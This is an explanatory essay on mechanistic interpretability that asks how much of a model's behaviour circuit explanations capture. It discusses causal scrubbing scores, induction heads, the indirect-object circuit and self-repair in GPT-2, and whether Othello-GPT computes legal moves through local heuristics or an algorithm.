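This hypothesis recovered 88%. The score rose to 93% when the researchers added that the two count-test heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The model doesn't strictly need this check, because a string that starts with a closing parenthesis always fails one of the other two tests. The check is a heuristic because it settles the answer for only some strings. So in this model, a narrow rule accounted for five of the twelve missing points. The researchers noted that the 88% score alone would not have made it clear that anything needed fixing.

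More detailed claims did worse. An account of how the depth test works at each position recovered 77%. Correcting for an imprecise first-layer head, which attends slightly to parentheses it should ignore, raised this to 84%. The correction was general because it applied at every position. All the detailed claims combined recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22.

One of the researchers later pointed out that this is worse than a constant guess. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.573. The score doesn't show this because the shuffled-label baseline has a loss of 4.30, and the constant guess would recover 87% against that baseline.

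The researcher still thought the explanation was meaningful. The scrubbed model is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to its loss, and rescaling its outputs would probably make it much better than the constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support this, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Another reader replied that such evaluations were fine, but that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without a very extensive justification.

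### Why 90% recovered is not 90% understood

Redwood Research described the percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treated it as an aid for comparing losses. But it can mislead even in comparisons, as it did with the parenthesis checker. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it should usually score lower. Yet when the researchers made the 77% hypothesis more specific by drawing different parts of a head's input from different strings, the score rose to 84%. Mixing the strings had removed misleading signals that would have been present if all the parts had come from the same string. The researchers did not consider the improvement legitimate.

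A false hypothesis can even get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds a list of numbers but always returns a result 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or -1. Under the false hypothesis that this number is irrelevant, the test can replace it at random. The error then falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. Such cancellation is more likely when the original model makes many errors, and checking individual examples can reveal it.

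The score also depends on what counts as the hypothesis. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris roughly estimated that replacing the induction heads with a simple program for exact induction would recover 10% to 20% of the heads' contribution. They listed several variants the program would miss, including longer matches, words that the model splits into tokens in different ways, and cases where A has been followed by different tokens before. Most of these extend the same procedure.

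The participants disagreed about what an unexplained remainder means. A different algorithm might be hidden in it, or clumsy ablations might produce it. One participant saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could simply be wrong. Nanda also expected models to be largely "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, so he doubted that any explanation would reach 99%.

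The small part of a model's performance that an explanation misses may still matter most. By the dialogue's rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would account for a model no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, so the missing 2% could include everything that made GPT-4 more capable.

The percentages in the induction experiment are most useful for showing which changes to the hypothesis helped. Allowing for the average effect of the first layer gained 27 percentage points, and the list of exceptions gained three. These gains depend on the order of the refinements, because improving the queries restores more of the total when the keys and values are already accurate.

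### Induction in later models

Later experiments have found the standard circuit in nearly pure form, but mostly in models trained only to match and copy. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) followed a two-layer model with nine heads per layer as it trained on such a task. At step 120, no head showed any sign of induction. By step 200, the loss had dropped, the first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and the second-layer heads had become induction heads. Other behaviors also help predict natural text, which may be why the standard account did so much worse on the model trained on it.

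According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the two-head circuit is sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In the 14-million-parameter model, changes in the heads' induction scores were small and mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became stronger as others became much weaker. If heads can compensate for one another like this, the effect of losing one head may understate how much the model relies on induction.

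Later work supports the suggestion that induction heads prefer longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined 13 heads that retrieve earlier text in a 7-billion-parameter model. All 13 gave more weight to two-token matches than to one-token matches, some by a factor of about ten. The paper cites D'Angelo and colleagues, who had found the same kind of weighting in models trained on synthetic data.

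But the length of the match did not fully determine where these heads attended. They sometimes favored a different earlier occurrence from the one a simple rule would select by comparing the tokens just before each occurrence. In four out of five of these cases, the recent text had no earlier repeat to match, and the heads still favored one occurrence based on other content. This looks more like soft induction than exact copying. The researchers did not ablate any of the heads, so these results show where the heads attend but not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

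## Picking the right name in GPT-2: when the unexplained part is not heuristics

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task *indirect object identification* (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

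A circuit of 26 attention heads reproduced 87% of that gap. Researchers studying this task have proposed several possible explanations for the missing 13% other than omitted heuristics. Other components may duplicate the circuit's work, the circuit may fit only one kind of sentence, or it may be one of many circuits that can do the task.

### The circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit carries out a short procedure:

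1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the mechanism backwards from the output using *path patching*. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, while path patching changes only what the component sends along chosen routes. It can therefore show which earlier heads determine where a later head attends. The replacement activations came from running the model on the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

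The main steps run in this order. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John". Four induction heads, helped by two previous-token heads, detect the repetition by another route. Their output points to the place where "John" first occurred, rather than copying the next word as in ordinary induction. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) then carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the next heads attend less to "John". These are three *name mover heads*, which attend to the names and copy whichever they attend to. With "John" inhibited, they put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average.

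The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information: which name to avoid, and where that name first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' output from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,p+0.99\,t$$

Here *p* is 1 if the position is right and -1 if it points to Mary. The value of *t* is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and -1 for "Mary". With the right name but the wrong position, the formula gives -1.32 and the measured value was -0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position mattered more than identity, and the position signal works equally well for any pair of names.

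The remaining ten heads fit the procedure less well. Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. The other eight are backup heads.

The researchers measured the 87% by ablating only attention heads and leaving every MLP running normally. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell to -1.1. These layers therefore do something essential that the explanation doesn't describe, and the unexplained 13% doesn't include it.

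The 13% also doesn't measure how many heads the circuit lacks. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference because the effects of its omissions nearly cancelled. The larger circuit was off by 0.46. Removing only the two negative name movers from the larger circuit raised its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's.

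### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, and the other four behaved in more varied ways.

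Such redundancy makes faithfulness an incomplete test, because a circuit that includes only one of two sufficient copies of a mechanism can still score 100%. The researchers also tested *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their logit differences. These stayed similar when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit lacked.

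Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this compensation on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared a head's *direct effect*, meaning what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has compensated for 0.3. They call this difference *self-repair*. It appeared in many later heads across several model families, but it was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head.

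Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a number *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. This step is called *layer normalisation*. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so *S* falls to a smaller value *S′*, and the division enlarges everything that is left. If only the final normalisation responds to the ablation, the change in the correct token's logit is

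$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the figure as "possibly 30%" of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They capped the share for each token between 0% and 100% to exclude extreme values, and they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise estimate. Normalisation still matters for faithfulness scores, because ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the length of the final vector, so some of the gap between the circuit and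 the model may come from rescaling.

Some MLP neurons also contribute, because they normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, and they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. That pattern would fit a set of narrow rules, though nobody has established what triggers each neuron.

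On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda observed the backup heads moving names even when nothing had been ablated. When they gave these heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the heads began to copy names. They suggest that several heads can copy names, and that once the earliest one has acted, the others usually have nothing left to do. An explanation that left out such heads would be incomplete, but the unexplained part would consist of the same general operation.

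### Circuits fitted to one kind of sentence

If GPT-2 small relied only on the three-step procedure, it should do badly when both names occur twice, because step 2 would drop them both. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift creates such a prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. But the model still favored the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts where the procedure gives no answer, and the researchers did not work out how.

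Running the circuit alone on these prompts could give a misleadingly good result. In the full model, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The circuit contains duplicate token heads only at the second "John", so it cannot mark "Mary" as a repeated name. It could therefore choose "Mary" more reliably than the full model does, and a third "Mary" would make no difference. A faithfulness score above 100% would then result from what the researchers included in the circuit, and would not show how the model handles doubled or tripled names.

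Language models may not use the same mechanism even for all ordinary IOI prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Whenever a head attended to a word, the method looked for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. The circuits formed distinct clusters, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. The circuits depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, while smaller changes of wording mattered more in Pythia-160M.

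In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their seven IOI variants included prompts with three people and prompts with letters in place of names. Each circuit contained the 5% of *edges*, or connections between components, that seemed most important for its variant. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

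| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. On the box task, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

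One-way transfer, the most common result, can occur with only one mechanism. In one case, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. The longer sums may use more of the same mechanism. An explanation based only on the shorter sums would then be overfitted to them, and the edges it lacked would not be heuristics.

The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each, without using the variant labels, and then looked for a circuit in each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs, and in four of them it produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more revealing than random ones.

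A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box questions, and the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found on each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks but almost nothing on each other's. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both single-task circuits.

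A few of these results support distinct mechanisms within a task, but most could arise because the explanation was based on too narrow a set of prompts. Even the distinct mechanisms may not be narrow enough to count as heuristics. If GPT-2 had one procedure for "Mary and John" and another for "John and Mary", each would cover half of all such prompts, whatever the names, and so would be far broader than a neuron for answers between 150 and 180.

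### Many circuits for one task

These comparisons assume that a search on a set of prompts finds the only circuit for those prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They give each edge in GPT-2 small a trainable score that determines whether it stays on, and they set the contribution of any edge that is off to zero. Training adjusts the scores until a small set of edges can do the task alone and the rest of the model can't. They then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

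For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges that either used. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

Twenty searches produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in all twenty circuits. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, so the overlap is unlikely to be accidental. The 11 shared edges alone kept accuracy above 90%.

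Three of the edges were enough for 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. This head is one of the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues found lower the right answer's logit in the intact model. With everything else set to zero, it receives nothing that could direct its attention. It probably attends evenly to all the words and lowers each name's logit once per occurrence. "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which is quite unlike the mechanism in the 26-head circuit.

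Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing two cut it to about 31%. When the researchers removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy on the whole task fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. New searches that could not use the three edges found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched separately for each order of the names, still without those edges, they found small circuits that worked well. This fits the dependence on name order that Franco and colleagues observed.

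Chen and colleagues also prove that such alternatives should exist, assuming that the model's preference for one answer on a given input is approximately a sum of contributions from its edges. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of edges, and thirty edges have over a billion subsets. With so many subsets, some that have little in common must add up to almost the same total. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these subsets all give the same answer despite the small differences between their totals.

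The theorem proves that alternative circuits exist, but not that the model relies on each of them. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because the circuits are all active when the model runs normally. But their main test runs each circuit with everything else set to zero. Edges that suffice under those conditions may play another role in the intact model, as those in the three-edge circuit probably do.

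The test is also easy to pass, since a circuit only has to rank two names correctly. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges on this test. This minimum overlap rose to 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Low overlap is also a poor guide to how circuits behave. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two search methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, and found that one method's circuits were more faithful.

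The part of a model that a circuit leaves unexplained is still harder to interpret when more than one circuit can do the task. Nearly all of the second IOI circuit lies outside the first, so it would count as unexplained by the first, even though it can do the whole task. What researchers find in the unexplained part therefore depends partly on which circuit their search returned.

### Recognising heuristics in a remainder

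To show that the unexplained part consists of heuristics, researchers have to look at which inputs it affects. A heuristic applies only under some condition, so ablating the component behind it should hurt performance mostly on inputs that meet that condition. Researchers should be able to describe those inputs before they see the results, because almost any ablation hurts some prompts more than others. Backup heads that copy any name do not meet this standard, and neither does a normalisation step that rescales every logit. The neurons that cancel the output of earlier heads might meet it, if someone could say in advance which prompts involve which neurons.

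A proposed heuristic should also let us predict, on new prompts, which answers will change when its component is removed and where the intact model will err because the rule points to the wrong answer. Ablating unrelated components of similar size should not produce the same errors. The rule behind the predictions must also cover only part of the task, because a general procedure can produce predictable errors too, as it did with the doubled names.

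One set of errors in GPT-2 small meets only some of these conditions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran the model on 300 IOI prompts, each about one of eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. They counted any next word except the right name as a failure, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the model chose the wrong person.

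A sparse autoencoder feature labelled as cryptographic keys was about 56 times as active on the failed prompts. This suggested that confusing door keys with encryption keys had disrupted the model's choice of name. But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the model failed on 75% to 93% of those about keys, but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one set. The errors fall on a subset of prompts identifiable in advance, but their cause is still unknown. If a heuristic is responsible, removing it should restore the right name after "the keys" and leave the model's answers to other prompts largely unchanged.

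## Othello-GPT: local board rules, and whether they amount to an algorithm

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and the other with white, take turns placing a disc on an empty square of an 8-by-8 grid. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs (across, down or diagonally) between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

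Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained it on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The model receives each game as a list of squares, without any description of the board or the rules, and learns to predict the next square. Because the training moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The model's top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

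### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of the board. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from the model's activity whether a square is black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 20.4% for linear probes, which can only take weighted sums.

Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the linear probes failed because they had the wrong labels. The model predicts moves for both players, and its activity encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes with these labels were up to 99.6% accurate in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's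 score means little unless we know how well simple inputs would predict the same thing. Here, always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is only 61.8% accurate.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the model's activity so that the probes decoded a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" on one square to the residual stream. With this edit, the model averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 positions in predicting the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without it.

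Late in the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board state. By then most empty squares are likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

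### A rule for the squares below A4

These experiments showed that the model represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager investigated this in 2024. Their best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, each limited to a small part of the board, but they could not rule out a single short algorithm working alongside these heuristics.

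The model needs no heuristics to tell whether a square is empty. A square stays empty until someone plays on it, so the model only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from the same study, some first-layer attention heads pass this information along. Nanda and colleagues found that after these heads run, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

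Working out who owns a disc is harder. Another note from the study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one case in detail. It concerns A4, a square on the top edge, and the three squares below it: B4, C4 and D4. The researchers number the layers from 0 to 7. In one game, the probe was undecided about C4 after layer 0 but correctly read it as "theirs" after layer 1. Much of this change came from neuron 421 in layer 1, which appears to follow a simple rule:

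*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not empty, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

A player who moves to A4 has often just captured the discs below it. The labels are relative to the player who moves next, so the captured discs count as "theirs". The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is empty, because every game starts with a disc there.

A neuron in layer 0 detects the move to A4 and activates neuron 421. Another layer-0 neuron blocks neuron 421 if B4 is still empty. If B4 is occupied, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from the move that filled it, which keeps the blocking neuron inactive. The note does not trace the corresponding check for C4.

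The rule is a heuristic because a move to A4 might capture discs along the top row or a diagonal instead. In 50 test games, neuron 421 behaved as follows when a player moved to A4:

| State of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Active, correctly |
| At least one empty | 6 | Silent |
| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Active, wrongly |

In the seven games where the neuron misfired, the model reached the right answer in a later layer. In one of them, B4 and C4 should have been "mine". The probe read them as "theirs" after layer 2, was inconclusive after layer 3, and read "mine" after layer 4. The reading was correct by layer 4 in all seven games, although the note does not identify which components corrected it. Lin and colleagues often saw the probabilities for a square rise and fall from layer to layer, which is what they would expect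 if many unreliable rules were adding up and cancelling out.

The A4 rule accounted for 20% to 25% of the change at C4 in the original game. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activation came from A4 having just been played. The next two neurons supplied another 30% of the MLP's contribution. Both also fire rarely and push several squares below A4 towards "theirs", so part of the change that the A4 rule doesn't explain seems to come from similar rules. This analysis covers only one square in one position, and the note does not establish whether the model computes the rest of the board in the same way.

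### Neurons for legal moves

Once the model has represented the board, it must compute the legal moves. A move is legal if the board contains at least one pattern in which a straight line from the empty square consists of one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns. They then looked for neurons that are active exactly when the board contains at least one pattern from a group that all make the same move legal.

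They scored each match with F1, which combines the share of the neuron's activations that occur on boards with one of its patterns and the share of boards with those patterns that activate the neuron. A perfect match scores 1. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, and those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of all patterns. Counting every neuron with a score above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

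These neurons are much more reliable than the A4 rule. Any one of the patterns makes the move legal, so a neuron that detects them is almost never wrong when active. It is narrow only because it covers one move and some of the ways that move can become legal.

Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of their moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps the model give all legal moves the same probability, which is the correct prediction because the training games were random.

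Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended this work by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then used the trees to predict what ablation would do. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They ablated the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to the first pattern, and compared the effect in positions containing only that pattern with the effect in positions containing only the other. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34.4% of the positions with the targeted pattern and in 7.9%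 of the others.

This is the kind of evidence that was missing for GPT-2's errors on prompts about keys, because the trees identify in advance which positions the ablation should affect. But in about two thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Some may be rules too long for a four-question tree, and others may involve groups of neurons that can be interpreted only together. They also cite Jim Maar, who in 2025 described circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and are not local rules. So we can't assume that the missing mechanisms are also heuristics.

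### A known algorithm can look like local checks

One objection to calling all this a bag of heuristics is that a fast parallel version of an ordinary algorithm would look much the same. The school method of addition, for example, works from right to left because each column needs the carry from the one before. A *carry-lookahead adder* is a circuit that finds all the carries at once.

Suppose we add two binary numbers and count the columns from 0, starting at the right. A column *generates* a carry if both of its digits are 1, which we write as $g_i=1$. It *passes on* an incoming carry if at least one of its digits is 1, which we write as $p_i=1$. For three-digit numbers, the carries out of the three columns are

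$$c_1=g_0$$
$$c_2=g_1\ \text{or}\ (p_1\ \text{and}\ g_0)$$
$$c_3=g_2\ \text{or}\ (p_2\ \text{and}\ g_1)\ \text{or}\ (p_2\ \text{and}\ p_1\ \text{and}\ g_0)$$

In binary, 5 + 3 is 101 + 011. Column 0, the rightmost, generates a carry, and columns 1 and 2 pass it on, so all three carries are 1. A digit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of its inputs (the two digits and the incoming carry) are 1. Here each column has two 1s, so the three digits are 000, and the last carry goes in front to give 1000, or 8.

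Someone examining this circuit piece by piece would find only small checks, such as "column 0 generates a carry, and columns 1 and 2 pass it on". Three-digit numbers need six of these checks and 64-digit numbers need 2,080. The circuit still carries out the same algorithm as the school method, even though no single check performs addition and the step-by-step order is gone.

The same thing happens with Othello's legal moves. A short program could find them with three nested loops: for every square, every one of the eight directions and every length of line that fits on the board, check for the pattern. If a computer ran all of these checks in parallel, there would be exactly 1,036 of them, the number that Lin and colleagues counted. (Of these, 76 are for the four centre squares, which are never empty, so the neurons may cover a larger share of the usable patterns than the percentages suggest.)

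### Uniformity

If a circuit can look like a mass of unrelated checks and still carry out an algorithm, we need a way to tell an algorithm from a mere collection of checks. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has one. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so adding longer numbers takes a different circuit, and the circuits for different lengths need not resemble one another. Someone could even build the right answers into each circuit by hand, and such a family of circuits could "solve" problems that no program can solve, including whether any given program will eventually stop.

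Theorists exclude this by requiring *uniformity*, which means that a single program must be able to generate the circuit for every input size. In this sense, an algorithm for parallel hardware is a finite description that produces the whole family. The carry-lookahead adder qualifies because one formula gives every carry for numbers of any length:

$$c_{i+1}=\bigvee_{j=0}^{i}\left(g_j\wedge p_{j+1}\wedge\dots\wedge p_i\right)$$

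Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". If a short program could generate Othello-GPT's rules in a similar way, they would amount to an algorithm, even though each rule covers only a few squares.

Othello-GPT works with only one board size, so there is no family of circuits for different sizes to test. A program can generate any finite list of rules by printing it, so the useful test for a single model is whether the program is shorter than the list. A model trained on modular addition passes easily because one short formula describes nearly every neuron.

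For Othello-GPT the answer is mixed. Three loops generate the full list of legal-move patterns, but a complete description would also have to include which patterns share a neuron. The rules for computing the board are less well understood. Othello works the same way in every direction, so a short program would presumably produce matching rules for other edge squares, but the detailed account covers only the A4 rule.

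The A4 rule is also sometimes wrong, unlike the adder's checks. The model could still be implementing an algorithm, since later gates in a circuit can suppress false branches. But the short description would then have to include these corrections, and researchers haven't worked out how the model makes them.

### Why a tidier method may not fit

Othello-GPT can't track the board as a person does, by updating it after every move, up to 60 times in a row. A layer's attention heads can read only what the layers below have computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete at the end of layer 5, the computation for move 21 can't read it until layer 6, but its own board should also have been finished by the end of layer 5.

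A component that determined which discs each move flips would have the same problem, because it would need to know who owned the discs before the move, and this depends on all the earlier flips. Nanda and colleagues point out that repeated updating would take as many layers as there are moves in the longest game. They were therefore surprised to find that the model encodes which discs the latest move flipped.

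The early layers have to work with partly computed information about the game so far, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to provide it. A more general rule, such as "look for this pattern anywhere on the board", might not save much computation, because the model would have to apply it at every location within the same pass. A bag of heuristics could therefore be close to the best solution available to an eight-layer transformer. This would explain why training produced one, but the unreliable rules would still not amount to an algorithm.

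Lin and colleagues raised a different possibility, that Othello-GPT may use many separate rules simply because it has room for them. It seems much too large for its task, since a model of the same size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games. A smaller model might have to learn a more compact method, so they suggested training models of different sizes and comparing them.

### Later work on Othello models

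Since 2025, researchers have found more regularity in how these models represent the board than in how they compute it. A linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions have common parts. Its probe has one vector for each square, one for each state, and a single rule for combining them. The probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the linear probe, and edits based on it changed the predicted moves as expected.

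In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The models used largely the same board representation for both games, and probes trained on one game could edit that representation in the other almost as well as probes trained on the other game itself. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in seven language models, so Othello-GPT is not a special case.

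A shared representation would make it easier to describe many rules at once with a short program. But the rules might still have no common form, because a model could use this representation to store the results of unrelated heuristics.

The model's errors may also be evidence, since a simple Othello program would make none. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. (The 0.01% error rate is lower because it counts only cases where the most probable move is illegal.) Lin and colleagues had proposed checking whether such errors occur in rare positions that the heuristics handle badly. The rise would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a general procedure that becomes less accurate as the list of moves gets longer.

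The model's robustness also depends on its training data. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this weakness. Championship games cover a much narrower range of positions, so a model can predict them well with rules that fail elsewhere.

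### Are heuristics all there is?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay from 2024, extends the conclusion about Othello-GPT to neural networks in general. It claims that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a neural network computes, including any search or planning. It also claims, more tentatively, that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The essay's evidence includes Othello-GPT and the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

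The essay defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. This definition is broader than a rule that covers only some inputs. Every check in the carry-lookahead adder could count as a heuristic, and so could every neuron in a network that does modular addition by one formula. The essay concedes that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough. It also warns that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which biases the evidence.

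The essay presents one testable prediction, that people will be able to understand networks once they have split them into heuristics. One critic replied that this doesn't follow, because each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand but the whole computer is not. The essay's author expected automated tools to help, and thought researchers would rarely need to follow so many heuristics at once.

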